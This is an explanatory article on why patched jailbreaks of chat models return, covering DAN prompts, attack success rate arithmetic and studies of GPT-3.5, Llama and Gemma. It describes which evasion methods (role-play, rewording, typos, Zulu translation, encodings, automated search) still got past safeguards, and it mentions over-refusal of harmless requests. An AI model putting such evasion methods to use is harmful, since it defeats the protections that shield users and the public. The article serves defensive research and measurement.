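# Patching known jailbreaks: what gets fixed, what comes back, and why

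## What a jailbreak is and what it means to patch one

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or arranging input that gets a language model to give output its developer trained or built it to withhold. The "Do Anything Now" prompts of 2022, which told ChatGPT to play a character without rules, were among the first to become famous. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer usually patches it. A patch is any change made in response to a known jailbreak, whether to the model or to the software around it. Often a reworded version of the same trick works soon afterwards. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares patching to whack-a-mole because each fix helps for a while but brings no general gain in robustness.

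### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model does not start out refusing requests. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) describes pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model a very large body of text from websites, books and code, and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next word better. Some of that text is about poisons, break-ins and malware, and the model picks up part of this content as it learns to predict the text. If someone asks the model a harmful question at this stage, it continues the text in whatever way its training data make likely, which may well be an answer.

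Refusal training comes next. It is a form of fine-tuning, a much smaller round of further training on selected material, and it works by example or by reward. To train by example, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar refusals. To train by reward, human raters, or a second model that has learned from their ratings, score the model's answers, and the weights are shifted towards answers that score well. Both methods alter the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and neither produces a list of forbidden topics that an engineer could add to. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a paper on defences for small language models, notes that reward training needs expensive human ratings and may fail on jailbreaks absent from training, while training on curated examples depends on how varied the examples are and can cause over-refusal,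 the refusal or blocking of a harmless request.

Developers then add filters around the model. The most important is the safeguard classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes trained refusals, classifiers that run during the conversation, and later analysis of usage patterns for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes nearly the same arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. When a harmful request fails, any of these layers may have stopped it. A jailbreak that works on the finished product has got past every layer that runs during the conversation.

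Developers do not always test the finished product. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the main model without the safeguards it uses in production. A success rate measured this way is a poor guide to what a customer could extract from the product. The card defines jailbreaks as prompts that circumvent refusal training, while Anthropic counts any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including classifiers.

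### One request, many wordings

Suppose a restaurant chain trains its chatbot to keep the recipe for the house sauce secret. A customer asks what is in the sauce, and the chatbot declines. The customer then asks it to play a retired cook reminiscing to an apprentice about making the sauce. He might instead ask in Zulu, ask how the kitchen made the sauce in the 1990s, or ask ten innocent-looking questions, each about one ingredient. These are all different ways of asking for the same information.

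Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, formally define a jailbreak as a transformation τ that turns a base request P into a new prompt P′ = τ(P). The jailbreak succeeds if the answer meets the original request P. If the chatbot plays the retired cook but leaves out the recipe, it has complied with P′ and the attack has failed.

An attack family is the set of all jailbreaks that use the same idea, such as role-play or translation. A variant is a reworded or altered member of a family that has already appeared, such as one that uses the founder's ghost instead of the retired cook. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, as if the retired cook could also be made to disclose the wage list and the supplier contracts. Anthropic treats universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind because a narrow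 one limits the attacker to a specific behaviour.

### Where a patch can go

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences into six stages: training, screening the input, modifying the input, intervening in the model's computation as it generates, revising the output, and screening the output. A developer responding to a public jailbreak can act at most of these stages. It can also take action against the user's account, which the six stages don't cover.

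| Place | What it can take into account | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole conversation, as the model processes it | New training data, a training run and fresh tests; the slowest route |
| Safeguard classifier | The request, the answer or both | New training data and retraining of a smaller model; a matter of weeks in Anthropic's published cases |
| Text filter | Literal strings, or simple statistics of the text | Writing and releasing a rule; no training |
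| System prompt | Nothing of its own; the model reads it along with the conversation | Editing a text; no training |
| Account bans | A user's record over many conversations | A decision on each account, once monitoring has flagged it |

Changing the weights is the thorough option, but *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes training-based defences as resource-intensive and in need of continual updates as jailbreaks evolve. Their advantage is that the model has to interpret the Zulu question to answer it, so a refusal trained into the weights can in principle respond to the meaning, whatever the wording.

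A text filter has no such access. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak defences, notes that developers build input filters from either auxiliary classifiers or hand-written rules. Developers can deploy a rule against the words "house sauce" the same day, but a simple misspelling can get past it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) lists perplexity checks among the rule-like methods. Perplexity measures how improbable a string of text is, so these checks can detect the gibberish that some automated attacks append to a request, but not a fluent story about a retired cook.

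Classifiers fall between the two in speed. After the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 over a reported jailbreak, Anthropic had a new classifier ready by 30 June. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the steps more clearly for a later revision. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution" (the written rules that separate blocked from permitted content), collected comments from experts, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked the result. That revision loosened the classifier, but tightening one presumably involves much the same steps. A classifier that reads answers also has an advantage over any input filter, because it can recognize a recipe however the user disguised the question, unless the user can get the answer in cipher as well.

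The system prompt is the set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation. It is as easy to edit as a text filter, and *SoK* treats safety instructions placed there as their own class of defence. But they work only as far as the model follows them, and a jailbreak is an input under which the model stops following such instructions.

Account measures address attacks that all the other measures miss. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. For example, a user could ask about ten ingredients in ten separate conversations, and no filter that checks one conversation at a time would catch it. Short of a ban, OpenAI applies stricter refusal rules to accounts it considers higher risk. A ban removes only one attacker, so the jailbreak still works for everyone else who knows it.

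Some jailbreaks have no quick patch in any of these places. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity allows a higher rating when a technique exploits a fundamental capability of the model and the fix will take a long time. Translation is an obvious candidate, because a developer can't reasonably remove a model's knowledge of a language such as Zulu.

### How far a patch reaches

Say the restaurant chain learns of the retired-cook prompt and patches it. The result can reach one of four levels.

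1. The exact prompt: the published wording no longer works.
2. Its variants: the founder's ghost and the talkative dishwasher fail too.
3. The whole attack family: no role-play obtains the recipe, including role-plays unlike any the developer had collected.
4. Unseen families: the patch also stops attacks built on other ideas, such as translation, of which the developer had no examples.

A test at one level gives no evidence about the next. Rerunning the published prompt can only establish the first level, and is useful mainly for catching regressions, where a model becomes vulnerable again to a jailbreak that an earlier version resisted. OpenAI runs regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. Testing the higher levels requires prompts that weren't used to make the patch. In its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, an attacking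 model that had generated none of the training data. Whether such a test reaches the third or fourth level depends on how far the ideas behind the held-out attacker's prompts differ from those used in training.

A patch's reach is the number of jailbreak techniques it blocks. This is different from a jailbreak's universality, which is the number of harmful requests it works on. A patch for a universal jailbreak can block just one wording of it.

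### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts:

ASR = (requests with at least one successful answer within k attempts) / (requests tested)

Papers calculate jailbreak success rates differently. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for instance, divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations. Whatever the denominator, the rate depends on the attack, who decides what counts as a success, and how many attempts the attacker gets.

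The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded. A crude judge looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every answer without one as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied such a judge to an attack that translates requests into languages with little text online. They tested 50 requests on each of three small open models, and the keyword judge counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes (96.0%). A language model following a stricter written standard, based on whether the answer is specific and convincing, counted 4 (2.7%). On one of the three models, 31 of 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Ranking judges from lenient to strict doesn't correct for such differences, because the order can change with the attack. A third judge, a trained classifier, counted no successes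 for a fiction-based attack to which the language-model judge gave 56 out of 150. Some researchers therefore check the judge against people. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, three human annotators reviewed a subset of the automated verdicts and settled disagreements by majority vote.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of a judge's errors for a single attempt per request. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

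tα + f(1 − α)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a patch that stops every attack still leaves a measured ASR of 10%. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but their measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions. A patch that changes the style of a model's answers can cause the same problem, since it may also change the judge's error rates.

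The number of attempts matters because chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 5%, an attacker who makes k = 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A patch that cuts p to 1% lowers that chance to about 18%. But an attacker who can make 100 attempts before his account is banned still has about a 63% chance.

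Repeated attempts can succeed even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their plain wording. With one answer per request, the stricter judge found no successes. With a hundred answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Comparisons between attacks are badly misleading when they ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one success.

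The formula assumes that p is the same at every attempt and that attempts are independent. An adaptive attacker, who studies each refusal and changes the attack in response, breaks both assumptions and may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Averages over many requests can also mislead. If the average is 5% because every request succeeds one time in twenty, twenty attempts raise the ASR to 64%. If it is 5% because one request in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, the ASR stays at 5% no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

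### Two explanations

Researchers offer two explanations for why patched jailbreaks return, and Cui and colleagues provide some support for both. The first is that the training data missed some phrasings. Developers assemble refusal examples by hand or by machine but can't anticipate every wording, so the model still answers requests that differ too much from the examples. If this is right, more varied examples should close the gaps.

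On the second view, learned refusal is itself weak because refusal training suppresses harmful answers without removing the model's ability to give them, and many kinds of pressure can overcome that suppression. If so, more training examples would stop the attacks they cover but would not fix the underlying weakness.

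## The "Do Anything Now" prompts and three versions of GPT-3.5

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within weeks Reddit users were posting the first "Do Anything Now" prompts, in which the user tells ChatGPT to answer as DAN, a chatbot that has broken free of OpenAI's rules. The user walkerspider, an engineering student, told Business Insider that he wrote the original that December in about an hour, after seeing others make "evil" versions of ChatGPT. He wanted a neutral version that ignored the preset restrictions, because he thought some of them blocked harmless content. Know Your Meme instead credits the first DAN guide, dated 15 December, to a user called Seabout.

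### From the first DAN to DAN 9.0

Users revised the prompt while OpenAI tried to stop it. Gorrell reports in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* that a third Reddit user posted DAN 5.0, which threatened the character with extinction, on 4 February 2023. Neowin compares this version to a game show in which the chatbot has tokens that it can lose by refusing.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, traced how the prompts spread. The earliest copy they found of the basic DAN text was on a Reddit forum, dated 8 January 2023. A month later, variants were appearing on other forums and on Discord, a chat service with invitation-only groups. A more elaborate family of prompts then told ChatGPT that it was running in a "developer mode" and had to make up an answer if it didn't know one. These prompts were on average more than twice as long as the basic ones. Across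 all the jailbreak prompts in the study, length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. But longer prompts were hardly more successful (the correlation was 0.156 and not statistically significant), so the extra text may have been mostly guesswork.

Most of the people who shared jailbreak prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days. Some knew that publicity leads to patches. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to public websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord posts asking members not to share the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The basic DAN prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, which the researchers tentatively attribute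 to continued patching.

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, compared four DAN versions in the spring of 2023. They took 78 jailbreak prompts from a website that collected them and combined each with 40 questions, five on each of eight topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricts. They asked every question five times, for 200 attempts per prompt on each model, and judged the answers by hand. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196, DAN 8.6 in 197, and DAN 9.0, the newest, in all 200.

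DAN 5.0 was even less effective than its count indicates, because the model answered every question on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak. These topics added 50 successes to each version's count. In the other 150 attempts, where the model might refuse, DAN 5.0 succeeded 43 times, while DAN 9.0 succeeded every time.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI having gradually begun to ban the older patterns. That is plausible, but they tested all four versions in the same period, and the counts would look the same if DAN 5.0 had always been the weaker prompt. Separating the two explanations requires running the same prompts on earlier and later versions of the model.

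### The same prompts on three snapshots

OpenAI offered dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. Each snapshot is a fixed version of the model that researchers can test again later. Shen and colleagues used the snapshots from 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023.

They had collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Users had labelled 1,405 of these as jailbreaks. As a check, three people independently sorted a random sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then grouped the jailbreaks by how many single-character edits it takes to turn one text into another. This produced 131 "communities" of similar prompts, most of them tiny. Eleven contained nine or more prompts, and the researchers chose five from each: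 the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random.

For the questions, they took 13 scenarios from OpenAI's usage policy:

- illegal activity, fraud, malware and economic harm
- hate speech, physical harm, pornography and violations of privacy
- political lobbying and government decisions
- legal, financial and health advice

GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, wrote 30 questions for each scenario, and the researchers reviewed them. With five repetitions of every question, the test came to

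13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repetitions × 11 communities × 5 prompts = 107,250 samples

ChatGLM, a small open model, judged whether each response answered the question. Its labels matched human labels on 89.8% of 400 samples. The ASR here is the share of individual responses that succeeded, so it does not account for repeated attempts by an attacker. The researchers also tested 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller communities.

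| Snapshot (2023) | Direct question, no jailbreak | Large communities: average | Large communities: best prompt | Small communities: average | Small communities: best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Success rates barely changed between March and June. By November, they had fallen below 10% for 39 of the 55 prompts from the large communities, including the prompts that had worked best before.

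The rate for direct questions is high because GPT-3.5 rarely refused questions on some of these topics. In March it answered 96.7% of the direct questions on political lobbying and 80.0% of those on financial advice, but only 5.3% of those on illegal activity. Jailbreaks mattered most on topics it usually refused, such as illegal activity, where the average jailbreak prompt raised the rate to 51.7% and the best one raised it to 100%.

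The success rate without a jailbreak stayed near 41% throughout, so GPT-3.5 had not become stricter about the questions themselves. In November, the average jailbreak did much worse than no jailbreak. A user who pasted in the DAN text before asking for financial advice was probably less likely to get an answer than one who simply asked.

Mistakes by the judge, ChatGLM, may account for most of the remaining 10.3%. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that ChatGLM counted about 14% of failed answers as successes, which would be enough to produce the whole November figure. ChatGLM presumably made fewer mistakes on flat refusals, but the true average could well be below 10%.

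### The refusal of "1 + 1"

OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) notes that safety improvements to these models often arrive without release notes. To look for clues, Shen and colleagues took prompts that no longer worked and replaced the harmful question with a harmless one, such as what 1 + 1 equals. The November snapshot still refused to answer.

If the model were refusing requests because they were harmful, it should have answered simple arithmetic. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI may have added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts. On this reading, the safeguard detected the wrapper (the role-play text around the question) and blocked any question inside it. Antivirus software similarly detects a known virus by its signature, a fixed pattern in the code. The low success rates in November also support the inference, because the same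 questions got far more answers without the wrapper.

The test can't show where the safeguard is, because these refusals could have come from a filter in front of the model or from new training that taught the model to decline anything resembling a DAN prompt. Shen and colleagues also don't say how many harmless questions they tried, or how many of the blocked prompts they tried them with.

Whichever method OpenAI used, it worked far better than the general-purpose filters of the time. Shen and colleagues tested three of these on the March snapshot. OpenAI's own moderation tool, which checks answers for harmful content, lowered the average ASR of 68.5% by only 9.1 percentage points. OpenChatKit's moderation model, which reads both question and answer, lowered it by 3.0 points, and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, which screens the question, by 1.9. The average ASR fell by almost 57 points between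 the June and November snapshots. Stock phrases about DAN are much easier to recognise than harmful content, which can be worded in any way.

It is hard to estimate how many harmless requests a safeguard against these jailbreaks would block. Few people use DAN prompts for harmless questions, so blocking the exact prompts would inconvenience almost nobody. But when Shen and colleagues mapped prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary role-play prompts, such as those for games and stories. A safeguard broad enough to catch every new DAN prompt might also block someone who wants ChatGPT to play a pirate. Shen and colleagues did not measure how often the November snapshot refused ordinary role-play.

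### Rewording the blocked prompts

If the safeguard recognises the wrapper by its wording, rewording the wrapper should make the safeguard less effective. Shen and colleagues tested this on the November snapshot by changing the prompts in three ways. They used software to translate the prompts into Chinese and back, had an earlier GPT-3.5 snapshot rewrite them under two different instructions, and added random typos to 1%, 5% or 10% of the words.

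| Change to the prompt | Average ASR | Best prompt's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3.5, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Rewriting by GPT-3.5, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

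Misspelling one word in twenty, which takes no skill, raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 77.8%, and misspelling one in ten raised it to 85.7%. The researchers also counted how many rewordings it took for a prompt to do better than its original. The averages were between seven and ten for all prompts and below four for the best ones. These counts don't measure how often an attacker has to ask a question before getting a harmful answer. If the researchers kept rewording each prompt until a version beat the original, as this measure suggests, part of the improvement comes from selecting the versions that scored higher.

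The averages are more favourable to OpenAI. No method brought the average above 38.8%, while the unchanged prompts had reached 67.1% in June. The reworded prompts did slightly worse on average than a direct question. The patch still stopped many altered prompts, so it evidently covered more than exact copies of known ones. It also worked on most prompts from the small communities, although on average only two accounts had shared each of these. Either OpenAI had collected prompts widely or the safeguard responded to features that many jailbreaks share. But three of the 129 prompts from the small communities still had an ASR above 80% without any rewording, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT.

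An attacker needs only one prompt that works and can find it by trial and error, so the most effective prompt matters more than the average one. By that measure, the patch weakened some variants of the DAN family but left others nearly as effective as before.

### Jailbreaks without a wrapper

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, tested the same three snapshots with the 390 questions that Shen and colleagues had written. He paired each question with 24 of their collected prompts and counted a success if any of the 24 worked. These fixed prompts succeeded on 77.2% of the questions for the March snapshot, 66.1% for June and 51.3% for November.

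The November figure is about five times the average that Shen and colleagues measured, mainly because Takemoto's attacker gets 24 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed on about 93% of the questions. The actual figure is much lower because the successes cluster on certain topics. In November the old prompts got answers to all the questions on legal advice, most of which GPT-3.5 also answered when asked directly, but to only 10.0% of those on illegal activity and 6.7% on fraud.

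Takemoto's own attack has the target model reword the harmful question in milder language and submits the result, up to 25 times, rather than using a fixed prompt. It succeeded on more than 80% of the questions on all three snapshots. In November it succeeded on 60.0% of the questions about illegal activity and 66.7% of those about fraud, topics on which direct questions had failed every time. Successful attacks took about four attempts on average.

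This attack contains very little that a safeguard against DAN prompts could recognise. It has no invented character and no set text widely copied from Reddit, and on GPT-3.5 the reworded questions were on average only 2.5 words longer than the originals. Takemoto also tested a reminder to behave responsibly, added to both the system prompt and the user's message. On the November snapshot, this cut the success rate of the fixed prompts from 51.3% to 35.9%, but that of his own attack only from 81.0% to 75.4%.

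The 80% figure probably overstates the harm. Takemoto's judge, another copy of GPT-3.5, checked whether the answer addressed the question directly, not how dangerous it was. He also acknowledges that repeated rewording can shift the meaning, so the model may sometimes have answered a milder question than the original. Even so, the method was no less successful in November than in March, while the fixed prompts succeeded a third less often. The November patch seems to have covered only the attack family that OpenAI had examples of.

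### GPT-4 and role-play since 2023

GPT-4 improved earlier than GPT-3.5. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June snapshots of both models on a range of tasks, including their response to a role-play jailbreak called AIM. On GPT-4, AIM got direct answers 78% of the time in March and 31% in June. On GPT-3.5 the rate fell only from 100% to 96%, and the DAN prompts also still worked on that model in June.

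The fall in AIM's success rate against GPT-4 need not have come from a patch aimed at AIM. Chen and colleagues also found that the June version of GPT-4 was worse at following instructions in general, including simple ones about the format of an answer. A role-play jailbreak is a set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less faithfully may also play the character less faithfully. The June version was also less willing to answer sensitive questions without a jailbreak. We can't tell from AIM's success rate alone which of these changes caused the fall, or whether OpenAI had also trained the model against AIM. The November snapshot of GPT-3.5 is the clearer case of a targeted patch, because its answers to direct questions hardly changed.

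In 2026 attackers still use role-play, often combining an invented character with other published techniques, such as a claim of authority or a request for made-up data. Some models still fail against the combination even though their safety training may already cover each technique. Results vary greatly between developers. In one test of a single combined prompt, several of the newest models never gave a fully harmful answer, while several models with openly available weights answered nearly every request. Reasoning before answering often helped models resist, though some older models only gave more harmful detail when they reasoned. In one recent open model, reasoning cut the attack's success rate from about a fifth to zero, and the model usually identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its reasoning. A model that resists this prompt may still fail against others. Auditors who combined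 known techniques into new attacks found universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models.

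## Old attacks tried again on newer models

Researchers have two ways to test whether a newer model is harder to jailbreak. They can replay the exact prompts that worked on an older model, or they can rerun the method that produced those prompts and let it adapt to the new model. In the restaurant example, a replay means pasting in last year's retired-cook prompt, while a rerun means asking the customer who wrote it to try again. A rerun better shows what a persistent attacker could still get.

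### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in early 2024

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024), later published as *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks to see what OpenAI's updates changed. They wrote or collected 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories that companies' usage policies restrict. Some attacks were role-play prompts from a public website, others translated or encoded the question, and the rest were automated. In PAIR, for example, one language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its judgments matched human labels on 94.8% of 640 responses.

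The researchers sent their GPT-3.5 prompts to an alias, an undated model name that OpenAI can point at any snapshot. The alias pointed to the June 2023 snapshot until 16 February 2024, then to one from January 2024. After the switch, every attack except PAIR became less successful. The role-play prompts and most translated or encoded ones largely stopped working. The automated methods remained more effective, including TAP, which explores several rewrites at once, and GPTFuzz, which randomly mutates human-written prompts.

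The GPT-4 alias pointed to the same snapshot throughout, and its results hardly changed, which makes GPT-4 a useful control. If the judge or the test had changed in February, the GPT-4 results would probably have changed too.

The GPT-3.5 alias skipped the November 2023 snapshot, on which Shen and colleagues found that most DAN prompts had stopped working. Part of the February drop may therefore be the November patch reaching users of the alias three months after it became available.

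*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) compared the June, November and January snapshots and found that November's did better against jailbreaks but was the worst of the three on two other tests. The jailbreaks were GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP. One of the other tests made small changes to ordinary inputs, such as replacing "happy" with "jovial" in a film review, to see whether the model would misjudge the reviewer's opinion. The other made the model choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one. OpenAI may have changed many things between snapshots, so the jailbreak patch need not have caused the decline, but customers who upgraded for the patch also got the weaker performance on these two tests.

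### Three generations of Llama

Chu and colleagues also ran 17 attack methods on small versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, three successive models from Meta. They reran most of the automated methods on each model to build new prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for selected methods.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no jailbreak | 31% | 39% | 39% |
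| AIM, a role-play prompt from 2023 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Base64, a text encoding | 11% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| LAA, a template with a randomly searched ending | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| Translation into Zulu | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| Encoding combined with instructions on how to answer | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 methods | 36% | 29% | 26% |

The average attack success rate fell with each model generation, and the famous role-play prompt stopped working. PAIR's success rate fell only slightly. Two other attacks became more successful, so Llama 3.1 regressed against those two even though it has the lowest average.

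AIM still worked on other companies' models. Chu and colleagues measured success rates of 88% on Google's PaLM 2, 93% on ChatGLM3 and 99% on Vicuna, an open model whose makers added no specific safeguards. A patch protects only the models of the developer who makes it, so people can keep using a public prompt by switching to another developer's model where it still works.

Chu and colleagues also took the prompts that nine of the methods had built for Vicuna and sent them unchanged to the Llama models. These replayed prompts had an average ASR of 28% on each of the three generations. When the same nine methods built prompts for each model separately, the averages were 51%, 45% and 39%. A researcher who only replayed the Vicuna prompts would have underestimated how vulnerable the models were and missed the improvement across generations. Replaying the prompts was also less effective than asking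 the question directly.

Not every study finds that Llama improved. Liu and colleagues, whose study shares several authors with Chu's, report that the Llama 3 models did much worse overall on all their tasks. The choice of jailbreak method doesn't explain the disagreement, because Chu and colleagues measured only small changes or declines for GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, the three methods both studies used. Differences in the questions, the judges or the exact models are more likely causes.

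### Models too weak to jailbreak

The rise in the Zulu attack's success rate from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 may reflect a better understanding of Zulu rather than weaker refusal. Vicuna answered 52% of direct questions but only 18% of those in Zulu and 15% of those in Base64. GPT-4 answered fewer direct questions (38%) but 76% of those in Zulu and 49% of those in Base64. Vicuna presumably couldn't read the Zulu and Base64 questions, so its lower rates aren't evidence of better safety training. Chu and colleagues likewise attribute GPT-4's weakness to these attacks to its greater ability.

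*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 questions about harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models overall, most clearly within a family. But they sometimes also succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models couldn't follow a long, multi-step attack and produced something incoherent or off-topic. A small model can therefore look safe on such a test and still answer a simpler version of the same attack. Upgrading to a larger model can also raise the success rate, even if the new model refuses just as readily.

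Their judge reveals this effect because it counts only complete answers to the original question. It splits a response into pieces, keeps the relevant ones, and checks whether together they provide what the attacker wanted. The researchers tested it on 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, after removing outright refusals. The full version agreed with human labels on 97.3% of the answers, and the cheaper version they used for the 12-model comparison agreed on 95.2%.

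They also tried the judging method of Chu and colleagues on these answers. Their accuracy figures imply that it counted about 305 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks, while the human annotators counted 73. The method had matched human labels on 94.8% of responses in its own paper, but the new test left out the easy cases, ran the judge on GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4, and required a complete answer. The two studies' success rates are not comparable. Trends within each study are more reliable, as long as the judge errs about equally often on every model.

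Some of the decline that Huang and colleagues found on newer models may also reflect a poor fit between the prompts and those models. For fairness and cost, they built the attack prompts with GPT-4o-mini or a small Llama 2 model, and also used these as the target when a method needed one. Some of the prompts tested on the newest models were therefore fitted to older ones. The Vicuna replays show how much weaker an attack can become when its prompts are used on a model they weren't fitted to.

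### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models have open weights, so a researcher can run successive generations on the same machine without worrying about aliases or hidden filters. Mitra (2026) did this in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* with Gemma 1 and 2 (2024), Gemma 3 (2025) and Gemma 4 (2026). The models also grew from 7 billion weights to 31 billion.

Mitra generated the attacks with an evolutionary search called MAP-Elites. The search keeps a grid of 288 cells, one for each combination of strategy (such as role-play), text encoding and category of harm. It starts from 400 harmful requests in a public test set, HarmBench, and repeatedly alters or combines the attacks it has stored. A judge scores the model's answer to each new attack, and the attack replaces the one in its cell if it scores higher. Each run had 200 rounds of 50 attacks, and Mitra did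 three runs per model generation with different random starting points.

The judge, a small Llama model, scored answers as follows:

- 0 for a refusal
- 0.1 for an answer that was neither harmful nor relevant
- 0.3 for a relevant but harmless answer
- 0.7 for a harmful answer that missed the topic
- 1 for an answer that was both harmful and relevant

An attack counted as a success if it scored 0.7 or more. The study's ASR is the share of attacks in the finished grid that succeeded, so it measures the best attacks the search found for each cell.

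| Measure | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests, ASR | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Attacks evolved against this model, ASR | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Of these, cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Of these, misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Evolved attacks that did not meet a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |

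Gemma 3 was more vulnerable to attack than the generations before and after it. Its lowest attack success rate in any run was 32.9%, above the highest for Gemma 2 (30.6%) and Gemma 4 (14.8%). The regression was concentrated in cybercrime and misinformation, while the rate for harassment stayed below 6% in every generation. Gemma 4 blocked almost all cybercrime attacks but, despite its low average, still gave harmful answers to about half of the misinformation attacks.

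Mitra suggests that image input may have caused the regression. Gemma 3 was the first generation to accept images, and the changes this required may have disrupted refusals that Google had trained on text. Gemma 4 also accepts images and did best, so any such damage is avoidable. Google may instead have changed the training data or the refusal training, or Gemma 3 may have been better at following complicated attacks. That last explanation is probably incomplete, because plain requests, which involve no complicated attack, also succeeded twice as often.

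Mitra then replayed the attacks from each grid on the other three generations. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of them got a harmful answer. Attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of those that had worked on Gemma 3 still worked.

Google's patches probably don't explain the low success rates, because attacks did little better when replayed from newer models on an older one. Those evolved against the three later generations succeeded only 4.7% to 7.9% of the time on Gemma 1, which Google can't have patched against attacks on models that did not exist yet. More likely, the search fits each attack so closely to one model that the attack fails on almost any other. On Gemma 3, the replayed attacks succeeded less often (4.5% to 6.7%) than the plain requests. A low replay rate is therefore poor evidence of a patch unless the same attacks are known to work on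 other models that never received it.

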